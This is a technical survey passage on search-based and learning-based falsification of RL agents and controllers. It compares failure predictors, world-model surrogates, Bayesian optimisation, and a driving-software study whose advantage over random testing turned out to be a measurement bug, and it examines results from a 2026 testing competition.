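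Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions. They left out data from the beginning of the agent's training, when it fails very often.

They use a simplified case to explain why old failures are informative. Suppose the probability that version θ of the agent fails from start x is

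f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the start and h is the fallibility of the version. If an early version fails once in 100 episodes and the final one once in 100,000, the early version supplies 1,000 times as many failures per episode from which to learn g. The network will estimate h poorly for the final version, but h multiplies every start by the same factor. It doesn't change which start ranks as the most dangerous, and the search needs only the ranking. Real agents won't follow this formula exactly, and if the final agent fails in ways that its predecessors never did, the predictor will miss those failures.

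The search draws n random starts, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and draws a new set if the agent passes. The table gives the median cost over five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random episodes per failure | Episodes with the predictor | Saving in episodes | Saving in time, including the predictor's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
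| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

The time saving is much smaller because training the predictor takes longer than the search. For the humanoid, training took 70 minutes and the search took six. Random testing took 77 hours on average, so the predictor is still clearly worth training.

A simpler way to use the log is to rerun the starts that made earlier versions fail. For the humanoid, this needed a median of 10,000 episodes, while random testing needed 11 times as many. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every start in its log, and on the driving task none of the few usable starts produced a failure.

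The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails, which an ordinary adversary can't do. The tester draws random starts, keeps each with probability √f, where f is its predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent only on those it keeps. Each failure is weighted by Z/√f, where Z is the average of √f over all random starts.

For example, suppose 1% of starts have a risk of 0.04 and the rest have a risk of 0.0001. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.01, so Z is 0.0119. About 17% of the runs go to the dangerous starts, and each failure there counts as only 0.06 of a failure, which keeps the estimate correct on average. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random sampling needed 510,000. The main risk is that the predictor will rate a dangerous start as safe. The tester will then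 rarely run it, so the estimate will usually be too low.

### INDAGO: a search inside the predictor

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) searched more actively for configurations with a high predicted risk of failure. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier on the starting configurations and outcomes in the log. It then takes a configuration that made the agent fail and changes the parameter that most influences the prediction. One version uses hill climbing, and another uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of configurations.

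The tests covered agents that park a car, make a humanoid walk or drive along a road. Each method proposed 100 configurations, and the table shows the average number that made the agent fail.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random pool, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
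| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but its driving failures mostly showed one kind of behaviour. Biagiola and Tonella therefore prefer hill climbing. When they resumed the agents' training on the failing configurations, the agents learned to handle all of them, so the configurations were solvable.

Replaying the failures in the parking log produced 31 failures, more than either version of INDAGO. Replay did worse than INDAGO on the humanoid and about as well as INDAGO's hill climber on the road. A tester with a log should therefore try replay first, since it needs no predictor.

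In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added diversity as a second goal to INDAGO. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, looks for configurations that have a high predicted risk and also differ from those it has already selected. It found up to 83% more distinct failures than INDAGO in driving and up to 40% more in parking.

### DreamTest: imagining the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier learns only from how each episode started and ended. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, also used the steps in between. Their surrogate is a world model, a network that learns how a situation changes from one step to the next. It learns the agent's behaviour too, so it can generate an episode without running either the simulator or the agent:

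1. The model turns a test configuration into a starting state.
2. It predicts the agent's next action and the state that follows, and repeats this from the predicted state.
3. At every step, it predicts the probability dₜ that the episode ends there, and the probability yₜ that such an ending is a failure.
4. It generates several of these imagined episodes, called rollouts, for the same configuration. They differ because the model draws parts of each state at random.

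The score of one rollout is the sum over all steps of

(probability of reaching step t) × dₜ × yₜ,

and the configuration's failure score is the average over its rollouts. Suppose an imagined drive has a 10% chance of ending at the first step and, if it continues, a 50% chance of ending at the second. Otherwise it ends at the third. The three endings have probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.135 = 0.56. Another rollout with a score of 0.2 would bring the average down to 0.38.

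Scoring each rollout by its highest failure prediction instead worked much worse, probably because one false alarm then decides the score. Xu and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failures above passes, on a scale where perfect ordering gets 1 and random ordering gets a value equal to the failure rate. In parking, where 2.6% of logged episodes failed, DreamTest got 0.156, compared with 0.039 when using the highest prediction.

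To check whether imagining the episode matters, they also trained a simple classifier on the world model's representation of the configuration. The ranking score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in driving, but only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid. The humanoid's starting pose and speed probably determine most of the outcome, whereas a car may leave the road at a bend it reaches much later.

The imagined episodes are fairly inaccurate. In driving, the imagined car sometimes keeps going past the point where it would have crashed in the real simulator. This matters less than it would if the imagined episodes replaced the simulator, because the search only needs them to put the tests in a useful order, and the real simulator confirms every failure.

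### Fifty simulator runs per search

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five other surrogates on similar parking, humanoid and driving tasks. They ran each search ten times, and each run could propose 50 configurations for the simulator. They combined the surrogates with three ways of choosing configurations. Ranking scores 3,000 candidates and takes the top 50, while the hill climber and the genetic algorithm start from logged failures, as in INDAGO. The table shows the best combination for DreamTest and the best for the other surrogates. Both average the scores of ten copies of the surrogate.

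| Task | New failures with DreamTest | With the strongest other surrogate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (genetic algorithm) | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | 22% |
| Driving | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (ranking) | 79% |

The humanoid gain is not statistically significant. A tester also wouldn't know beforehand which search to use. In parking, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures with hill climbing and 6.6 with ranking, while in driving it found 4.7 with hill climbing and 12.2 with ranking. Ranking is a reasonable default, because DreamTest with ranking significantly outperformed INDAGO's classifier on all three tasks.

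To check that the failures weren't all alike, Xu and colleagues grouped them by how the agent moved and counted how many groups each method found failures in. The result can depend on the number of groups, so they tried every number from 2 to 40. In parking and for the humanoid, DreamTest with ranking covered more groups than the other methods for almost every number tried. In driving it did so only when the failures were divided fairly finely.

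Random sampling found 0.5 new failures per 50 runs in parking, at most 4 for the humanoid and at most 0.7 in driving. The driving figure is oddly low, because when Xu and colleagues reran roads from the log with the final agent, 12.8% of them produced a failure, or about six in 50. The random baseline therefore seems to have used much easier roads than those in the log. A random search over roads as hard as the logged ones might have nearly matched the strongest baseline.

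### Outdated labels and replayed failures

DreamTest's evaluation corrects two weaknesses in earlier evaluations of these surrogates. The first is that they treated the outcomes recorded in the log as correct, even though the agent may have improved since then. Xu and colleagues reran most of the configurations with the final agent. Only 2% of the parking outcomes changed, but failures are rare, and 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures (about 60%) had become passes.

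For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. These numbers are nearly equal, so much of the difference is probably chance rather than improvement. If so, a single run gives a noisy label even with the final agent. DreamTest still ranked failures best on all three tasks with the new labels, although its lead over two surrogates on the humanoid was not significant.

The other weakness is that a search starting from logged failures can return a starting configuration unchanged, and a plain count of failures then includes one the tester already had. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its configuration differs from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places.

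This changes the driving results considerably. With the genetic algorithm, 36.8 of DreamTest's 50 proposals made the agent fail, about three times as many as the 12.2 from ranking, but 33 of them were exact copies of logged failures. The 3.8 new failures covered an average of 1.1 groups of behaviour, compared with 4.8 groups for the failures from ranking. The count of groups is a useful second check because the rounding rule is lenient. Moving a parked car's starting position by a millimetre could make an old failure count as new.

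### The trouble with the highest score

A search that always picks the test with the highest predicted chance of failure is purely exploitative. It maximizes the predictor's output, which can differ greatly from how the agent behaves. For example, of the unseen configurations that INDAGO's parking classifier labelled as failures, only 24% were failures. If such a classifier wrongly rates a harmless layout as the most dangerous, the search will keep proposing that layout and small variations of it.

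Uesato and colleagues point out that with a perfect predictor, the best strategy would be to run the most dangerous start repeatedly. Since their predictor is imperfect, they draw a new random pool each time, so a start with a wrongly high score is unlikely to appear twice. The pool size n sets the balance between exploration and exploitation. The search is random sampling at n = 1 and approaches pure maximisation of the predicted score as n grows.

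| Agent | A tenth of the usual pool | Usual pool | Ten times the usual pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (usual n = 1,000) | 23 episodes | 5 | 3 |
| Humanoid (usual n = 10,000) | 173 episodes | 33 | 11 |

In these tests, more exploitation was better throughout the range. The predictor's highest scores were apparently good enough, and the fresh pools supplied enough variety for a search that needed only one failure.

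DreamTest's copied driving failures show the opposite problem, where the predictions are correct but not useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm stays in the dangerous region around a logged road because the model identifies that region accurately. Two of the five other surrogates, both less accurate, found more new failures with the same algorithm, though the differences were not significant. Their noisier scores may have let the search move away from that region.

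Neither DreamTest nor INDAGO updates its predictor during a search. DreamTest chooses all 50 configurations before the simulator runs any of them. All 50 can then run at once, but if the first ten pass because of the same mistake in the predictor, the other 40 still run.

### Bayesian optimisation: subtracting the uncertainty

Bayesian optimisation updates its surrogate after every run and accounts for the uncertainty in each prediction. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a candidate's robustness from the results of similar tests. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small near earlier tests and large far from them.

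Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, select the candidate with the lowest value of

m − κσ,

where m is the predicted robustness, σ is its standard deviation and κ sets the amount of exploration. It plays the same role as the exploration bonus in tree search, but it depends on how much the search knows about similar tests, and not only on how often it has tried this one.

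Suppose candidate A closely resembles earlier tests and has m = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, while candidate B is unlike any earlier test and has m = 2 and σ = 1.

| κ | Score of A | Score of B | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | A |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | A |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | B |

With κ = 0, the rule uses only the prediction, like a search for the highest failure score. With κ = 2, it selects B. If B then turns out to have a robustness of 2.2, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the search returns to A.

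B is the better choice for a tester who wants a first failure. If the model is right, A fails only if its result is at least five standard deviations below the prediction, a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. B needs to be only two below, a chance of 1 in 44. A wide spread is preferable to a good average here for the same reason as in the example of the pedestrian who turns back. DreamTest could use something similar, since the spread among its ten models' scores is a rough measure of uncertainty, but Xu and colleagues only average the scores.

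The rule depends on the model being roughly accurate. Ghosh and colleagues tested a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill, with a requirement that combined several conditions. When they fitted a single Gaussian process to the combined robustness, the search found fewer failures in 200 runs than random sampling did. Combining conditions with "and" and "or" puts sharp corners in the robustness, which a smooth model fits poorly. When they gave each condition its own model and combined the predictions, the search found far more failures than random sampling.

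Bayesian optimisation can also provide some assurance when it finds no failure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the predicted robustness minus κ standard deviations is above zero for every possible test, the system is safe with high probability. The proof requires a suitable κ and a known limit on how irregular the robustness can be. For a black box, a tester would usually have to guess that limit.

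The method's savings vary. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports searches of 12,016 candidate inputs for failures of a world model, with 64 queries per search. A Gaussian-process rule of this kind reached the failure threshold in 40.6% of searches, compared with 10.9% for random search. At that rate, random search would need about 290 queries, 4.5 times as many, to succeed as often.

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) reports a much smaller difference for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The lowest robustness after 25 iterations averaged −0.099 with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and −0.098 with random search. Failures were common in that test, so a smarter search could save few runs. The paper's own method also chooses between two simulators, by dividing the expected information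 from a run by the computation the run requires. It reached an average of −0.102 and used 10% to 20% fewer runs of the high-fidelity simulator.

Gaussian processes also become slow and need more data as the number of inputs grows. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) reports that its method needs fewer simulations than other approaches, but that its main problem is the amount of computation needed to make predictions.

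### What the log costs

The run counts for Uesato and colleagues, INDAGO and DreamTest exclude the episodes in the training log. This is fair if the developer has already trained the agent and kept the records. INDAGO needs only the configuration and outcome of each episode, but DreamTest also needs every observation, action and reward, which a developer may not have stored. A customer who buys a finished agent may have neither kind of record.

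DreamTest's driving log contains 5,779 episodes. At about half a minute per run, collecting that many would take 48 hours. Random sampling would find about 80 failures in that time, even at 0.7 failures per 50 runs, and the tester could stop there. A new log of only the finished agent's runs would also be less useful, because it would lack the frequent failures of weaker versions of the agent.

Even with a log, training the surrogate takes time. One DreamTest model for driving takes about an hour, and ten take ten hours if they train one after another. The ten models then found 12.2 new failures in half an hour. A search without a surrogate finds 0.7 failures per 50 runs, so it would need about 870 runs, or seven hours, to find as many. Training all ten therefore saves time only from the second search onwards. A single model found 7.7 new failures after one hour of training. Matching that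 without a surrogate would take 550 runs, or more than four and a half hours, so a single model saves time on the first search. If the tester can generate new roads as difficult as those in the log, though, random sampling would find 12 failures in under an hour, and neither one model nor ten would be worth training for a single search.

Searching the surrogate can take longer than everything else. In driving, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours to propose 50 roads because most of its small changes to logged roads produced invalid roads. Ranking finished the same job in less than half an hour, including the simulator runs.

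A hand-written controller has no training log, so a surrogate for the aircraft and gearbox systems in the earlier sections has to learn from simulator runs made for that purpose, as surrogate tools in the 2026 competition do. Those runs should count toward the simulation budget.

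## Driving software: an advantage over random testing that did not replicate

An adversary that learns while it searches has no separate training phase that could be left out of the budget, so it should be simple to compare with random testing by giving both methods the same time and counting the failures each finds. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) made this comparison on driving software and reported a large advantage for learning. A later replication found that the study's code had counted collisions differently for the two methods.

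### One table per requirement

The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using camera images and laser scans. It drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator, along a straight road or through a left or right turn, with another car ahead and a pedestrian nearby. At every simulator step, the adversary, MORLOT, made one of 17 small changes to the scene, such as raising the front car's throttle by 0.1 or thickening the fog.

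The car has six requirements. It must stay in its lane, obey traffic lights, reach its destination in time, and avoid the car in front, pedestrians and fixed objects such as signs. MORLOT tries to make the car violate as many of these as it can within four hours.

It uses Q-learning in its original form, with a table of values for each state and action instead of a neural network. There is one table per requirement. For most requirements, the reward is 1/distance until a violation, where the distance is to the car in front, say, and 1,000,000 for a violation. Each step works as follows:

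1. Among the requirements not yet violated, MORLOT selects the one with the highest reward at the previous step.
2. With probability ε it makes a random change. Otherwise it makes the change with the highest value in that requirement's table.
3. It updates all the tables with the new rewards.

The exploration rate ε falls from 1 to 0.1 during the first 48 minutes and then stays there, so about 19% of the changes over the whole search should be random.

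Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random changes and with two genetic algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, which choose the whole sequence of changes before a run starts. They ran each method ten times per route. The table shows the average number of requirements violated, out of six.

| Route | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Left turn | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
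| Right turn | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

MORLOT's lead was statistically significant on every route. The widest gap was in collisions with the car in front, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 searches and the other three methods in none of their 90. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the front car well enough to cause them.

### Two ways of counting a collision

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random testing in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 searches per route. They found an initially undocumented setting in the released code that changes how the program detects violations.

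CARLA's sensors register a collision when the boxes around two objects touch, and the program writes it to a file. With the setting on, which was the default, MORLOT reads the file after every step and then deletes it. Random testing reads the file only at the end of a run, so it detects only collisions from the last step this way. For the rest of the run, it uses a distance calculated from the centres of the two boxes. Depending on the angle of impact, this distance can stay slightly above zero in a real collision, in which case the program records no violation.

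Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing both ways. The table shows the average number of violations per search.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, default setting | Random, using the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the default setting, random testing again recorded no collisions with the car in front. With the sensors, it recorded 1.5, 9.2 and 0.45 per search on the three routes, close to MORLOT's 1.4, 9.6 and 0.6. The two methods also found violations of about the same number of requirements, with no significant difference on any route.

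The same flaw may explain why MOSA and FITEST never hit the car in front, although Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun them. Zero collisions in 90 searches was a good reason to check the measurement, since the competing method caused collisions in every search on two of the routes.

### Why MORLOT behaved like random testing

A Q-table is useful only if the search returns to states it has seen before. Ul Haq and colleagues write that MORLOT divides the road into a grid and rounds speeds to one decimal place, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joined the unrounded values of 19 variables into one label. Nearly every step therefore produced a new state and added a row to the table with no experience to exploit. MORLOT's exploration rate was nominally 10% for most of the search, but in practice it was probably close to 100%.

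Rounding might not have been enough to fix this. In the published description, rain has 41 levels, fog 41 and light 61, which gives about 100,000 combinations even without the cars' positions and speeds. A simulation takes five minutes on average and has at most 2,500 steps, so a four-hour search has at most about 120,000 steps. Each run starts in the same weather, which limits the combinations that occur, but the table would still have been very sparse.

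The rewards were the other suspected cause. MORLOT usually violates the easy requirements early and then tries to make the car hit fixed objects, because the car often drives close enough to them to earn a high reward. But neither study recorded a collision with a fixed object, so MORLOT used the rest of its budget on a requirement that it could hardly violate. The bandit methods for the gearbox would have handled this better, since they reward a reduction in the margin and give neglected requirements a bonus, while MORLOT only rewards closeness itself.

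Some of the rewards also carry little information. The traffic-light reward, like the one in the crosswalk study, is sparse because it stays at zero until the car runs a red light. The reward for keeping the car from its destination is highest at the start of the route, whatever the adversary does.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used deep reinforcement learning to test a different driving program and compared two ways of combining several rewards. One learner averaged the rewards with equal weights. The other drew new weights for each episode, so it might concentrate on collisions in one episode and on delaying the car in the next. The two were about equally effective in many cases. Varying the weights produced more violations and more varied ones, while the fixed average produced more severe ones.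 A simple average may therefore be good enough for a tester who needs one serious failure.

### A deep learner with one goal

Giamattei and colleagues then addressed both suspected causes. They limited the search to one requirement (avoiding the car in front) and replaced the Q-table with a deep Q-network, which can generalise between similar states. They also ran the old Q-table on this requirement. The table below scores each method on how many failures it found and how early, where 1 is the best score any search achieved.

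| Route | Deep Q-network | Q-table | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Left turn | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Right turn | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The deep learner caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, a significant difference, but significantly fewer on the left turn. The Q-table was no better than random testing on any route, so removing the conflict between rewards was not enough. The bigger problem was probably that the states in the table did not repeat.

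The left turn shows how a reward for closeness can lead an adversary away from causing collisions. On all three routes, most collisions happen because the front car hits an obstacle and stops with its tail in the lane, and TransFuser fails to avoid it. On the left turn, an obstacle lies straight ahead of the starting point. Random steering changes mostly cancel out, so the front car drives straight into it. The deep learner steers the front car back towards the tested car, which earns more reward but rarely causes a collision.

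The discount factor of 0.9 may have contributed. In the MORLOT runs, the reward for closeness to the car in front averaged about 12 per step, and receiving that indefinitely has a discounted value of 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120. The reward for a collision is 1,000,000, but its discounted value is only about 120 when the collision is 86 steps away. A run can last 2,500 steps, and if the collision is more than 86 steps away, the learner gets a higher return by staying close. Raising the discount factor would have been an easy fix to try. Giamattei and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the probability of a collision and holding each action for several steps so that its effect becomes visible.

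They also tested the deep learner on two other requirements. For the requirement to stay in the lane, it did not differ significantly from random testing on any route. For the requirement to avoid pedestrians, it did significantly worse on two routes and seemed to do better on the left turn, though that difference narrowly missed significance. Over the nine combinations of requirement and route, learning was significantly better in two and significantly worse in three.

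Giamattei and colleagues argue that learning helps most where random testing rarely finds a failure. Their results mostly fit this. In four hours, random testing caused about one collision with the front car on the straight road, fewer than one on the right turn and eleven on the left turn. A tester doesn't need to know beforehand whether random testing will rarely find failures on a route, because the deep learner's first 48 minutes consist largely of random actions. If those produce several failures, the tester can continue at random.

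### When training episodes count

Neither study reports how many episodes the learners trained on. At five minutes per simulation, four hours is enough for about 48 episodes, and ε is still decreasing during the first ten or so. The deep learner may have run more, because its episodes end as soon as it causes a collision or the tested car overtakes.

All of these training episodes count towards the budget, and the failures found in them count as well. This is the right way to compare methods for finding a first failure. If the adversary causes a collision in its third training episode, the tester has used three episodes and can stop. On the straight road, the deep learner reached its first collision about an hour sooner than random testing, including all of its training.

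Many studies instead train the adversary first and then report how often it causes failures. That can make learning look far more efficient than it is. Suppose random testing causes a failure with probability p per episode, and an adversary trained for T episodes causes one with probability q. To obtain k failures after training, the adversary needs T + k/q episodes on average, compared with k/p for random testing. Training pays for itself once

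k > T / (1/p − 1/q).

With p = 1%, q = 50% and T = 2,000, the trained adversary causes failures 50 times as often as random testing, but once training is included, it needs fewer episodes only from the 21st failure on. Counting failures found during training hardly changes this figure, because the trained adversary would need only about 20 episodes to produce ten more. Counting them matters much more when measuring the number of episodes to the first failure, which may come long before training ends.

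The truck adversary of Warner and colleagues caused a collision in nearly every episode after 1,000 episodes of training. Random sampling caused none in 2,000 episodes, so with 95% confidence it needs at least 668 episodes per collision on average. At that rate, the adversary has used fewer episodes than random sampling by the second collision, including its training, or by the ninth if the 4,500 tuning episodes are counted too.

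Ul Haq and colleagues suggest keeping MORLOT's tables for testing the next version of the software, but the tables will be of little use if almost no state recurs.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Separate training makes more sense when the tester wants to know how often a vehicle crashes, because estimating that rate requires many crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an adversary for this purpose in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Most vehicles around the automated car drive as people do in recorded traffic, and the adversary sets the probability that the most dangerous one makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

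Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that most of the training data contain no information about them. Feng and colleagues therefore edit the data:

1. At each step, a formula gives a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second.
2. If the adversary's choice can't noticeably affect that chance, the program drops the step from the training data.
3. The program joins the remaining steps, so that each critical moment leads directly to the next. The reward at the end passes back along this shortened chain.
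4. If an episode has no critical steps, the program drops all of it.

In one crash, a vehicle cuts in and makes the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changes lanes into the tested car. The 28 steps in between are left out of the data, so the learner can more easily connect the cut-in with the crash.

Feng and colleagues tested the editing on a task close to falsification, in which the adversary earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The editing removed 99.3% of the steps. The algorithm raised the crash rate when trained on the edited data but made no progress when trained on all the data. They also prove that the editing leaves the average learning signal unchanged and, under an assumption that holds early in training, reduces its variance by the share of steps removed.

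The formula for critical moments adds information that the sparse reward does not contain. If the formula does not cover a kind of danger, the learner gets no data about that danger. The simulator still has to run the dropped steps, so dropping them does not save simulation time.

### Estimating a crash rate

To estimate the crash rate, Feng and colleagues weight each crash, as Uesato and colleagues did with the humanoid's falls. The weight is W = P/q, where P is the probability of the run in normal traffic and q is its probability with the adversary. A crash that the adversary makes 1,000 times as likely counts as 0.001. The reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a crash. The penalty grows with the weight, because a few heavily weighted crashes make the estimate unreliable.

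With this reward, an adversary that collects its own training data can score well by avoiding crashes. Feng and colleagues prevent this by using a separate, fixed exploration policy to collect the data throughout training. This policy makes the hostile manoeuvre with probability 1% and otherwise drives normally. When they let the learner collect its own data instead, the estimated crash rate was too low.

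In the basic simulation, a car drives 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The target was a 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate.

| | Normal traffic | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Average tests per crash | 6.3 million | 312 |
| Tests for the estimate | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Crashes in those tests | about 30 | about 290 |

The adversary causes crashes about 20,000 times as often. But because its crashes have unequal weights, the estimate needs nearly ten times as many of them, so the speed-up is only about 2,100 times. The same adversary would therefore look nearly ten times better in a study of first failures that ignored training.

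Neither figure includes training, which ran on 500 processor cores. Each round of training collected 60,000 steps. If these were all critical steps, which make up 0.22% of the total here, one round required about 27 million simulated steps. At ten steps per second and motorway speed, that is roughly 200,000 tests, more than the whole evaluation afterwards. Training could run for about 900 rounds before it used as much simulation as one estimate from normal traffic requires, or about 30 rounds before it used as much as a first crash in normal traffic requires.

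The often-quoted speed-up of 10³ to 10⁵ combines results from two kinds of test. In the motorway simulations, the speed-up was between 940 and 2,300. The figure of 10⁵ comes from tests of a real car in virtual traffic on two tracks, where the estimates took 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million each in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic models for these tracks to keep the number of tests manageable, so the simulation figures are probably a better guide to how much testing the method saves.

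## The 2026 falsification competition: learners, surrogates, language models and random sampling

Research groups usually test their own adversary against baselines they set up themselves, which is why it took two years for anyone to notice that MORLOT's apparent advantage over random testing was an error. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition makes comparison easier by giving every group the same models and requirements. Eight tools took part in its 2026 falsification category. The two new ones were CRLFal, the reinforcement learner that tested the automatic transmission, and GLLMPro, which uses a language model as the adversary.

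### The rules

Every tool gets ten trials at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulator runs per trial. Khandait and colleagues report the falsification rate and the mean and median number of runs. They also report results for uniform random sampling.

The competition has two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses the shape of its input signals. In the fixed format, the rules set the shape, such as five-second pedal steps for the transmission.

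The teams submit the inputs that caused failures. The organisers then replay these inputs to confirm that the rules allow them and that they break the requirement. This check doesn't yet cover every model.

### Averages that leave out failed trials

The published mean covers successful trials only, which can flatter a tool that often fails. Suppose tool A finds a failure in two trials, after 10 and 20 runs, and uses all 1,500 runs in the other eight. Tool B finds one in every trial, after 100 runs each time. The published means are 15 for A and 100 for B. But A used 12,030 runs to find two failures, or 6,015 per failure. A fairer figure is

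runs per failure = published mean + budget × (failed trials / successful trials).

This also happens in the real results. For the model of a line of five cars from the transmission studies, requirement CCx is that all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. In the fixed format, the tool ATheNA violated it in three trials, using a mean of 46.7 runs, and random sampling violated it in six, using a mean of 396.7. By the formula, ATheNA needed about 3,550 runs per failure found and random sampling about 1,400.

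A small budget also lowers the mean. CRLFal stopped after 100 runs, so its mean can't exceed 100. On AT6b, a transmission requirement, random sampling took 472.2 runs on average. If it had stopped after 100, it would have succeeded in about two trials out of ten, with a mean of roughly 48 runs in those two. That mean is lower than CRLFal's 53.3, even though CRLFal succeeded in all ten trials.

### CRLFal against random sampling

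CRLFal, which rewards each input by how close it comes to causing a violation, competed only in the fixed format. Its entries in the free-format table are copied from the fixed format, so comparing them with the other results there is misleading. For AT51, a gear requirement, CRLFal's entry is 40.7 runs. Random sampling needed only 20.5 runs in the fixed format and broke the requirement in all ten trials. In the free format, it broke the requirement in one trial out of ten, after 923 runs, which makes CRLFal look far better in that table.

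The table therefore uses the fixed format for both. It gives the mean number of runs, and all ten trials succeeded unless otherwise noted.

| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|
| AT53: after a shift into third gear, the car stays in third for 2.5 seconds | 1.5 | 13 |
| AT2: the engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| AT51: like AT53, for first gear | 20.5 | 40.7 |
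| AT52: like AT53, for second gear | 74.1 | 13.2 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472.2 | 53.3 |
| AT1: the speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | no failures | 30.7 |
| CC4: the gap between the last two of the five cars keeps returning to at least 8 for five seconds at a time | no failures | 43.6 (8 of 10) |

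CRLFal competed on 16 requirements, all for the transmission and the five cars. It needed fewer runs than random sampling on 13 of them and succeeded in 158 of 160 trials, compared with 136 for random sampling.

Whether CRLFal beats random sampling depends mostly on how many runs random sampling needs. On ten requirements, random sampling needed more than 35 runs or failed in some trials, and CRLFal did better on all ten. On the other six, each method won three, and the difference was never much more than 20 runs. On AT2, the mean of 18.8 runs has a standard error of about 6 because there were only ten trials, so the two methods are effectively tied.

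The gear requirements fit this pattern, although their robustness gives the learner no gradual signal. CRLFal lost on the requirements for first and third gear, which random sampling falsifies quickly, and won on those for second and fourth, which random sampling takes longer to falsify.

CRLFal can find failures in far fewer runs than random sampling. On AT1, random sampling found no failures in 15,000 episodes, so with 95% confidence it needs at least 5,000 on average to find one, over 160 times as many as CRLFal. On CC4, random sampling also found none in 15,000 episodes, while CRLFal needed about 69 runs per failure, counting its two unsuccessful trials.

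Learning probably contributed little to some of the smaller wins. A transmission run involves about seven decisions, and CRLFal trains on batches of 64 past steps. If it starts training only once it has a full batch, as is usual, it doesn't train before the tenth run. Half of its AT52 trials had ended by the fifth run. An untrained network probably outputs similar pedal positions throughout a run, and holding the throttle down for the first eight seconds is a good way to break AT52. To break AT53, the throttle has to drop from full to almost nothing, which might explain why CRLFal was so much slower than random sampling there. Running the untrained network with its usual noise would have been a useful baseline. Training had time to contribute on AT1 and AT6b.

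### ARIsTEO: searching a copy of the system

Other tools save runs with surrogates. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that predict the score of a test, as in Bayesian optimisation, from those that imitate the system itself. ARIsTEO, which Menghi and colleagues built for simulations that take hours, uses the second kind:

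1. Run the real model once and fit a surrogate to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search the surrogate for an input that breaks the requirement.
3. Run the real model on that input. If it fails too, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the new data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

In the competition, the surrogate was a simple linear formula. For one input u and one output y, it is

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3).

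The surrogate computes each new output as a weighted sum of the last two outputs and two slightly older inputs, and fitting it means choosing the four weights. Evaluating the surrogate takes almost no time, so ARIsTEO can try up to 1,500 inputs on it before choosing the next real run.

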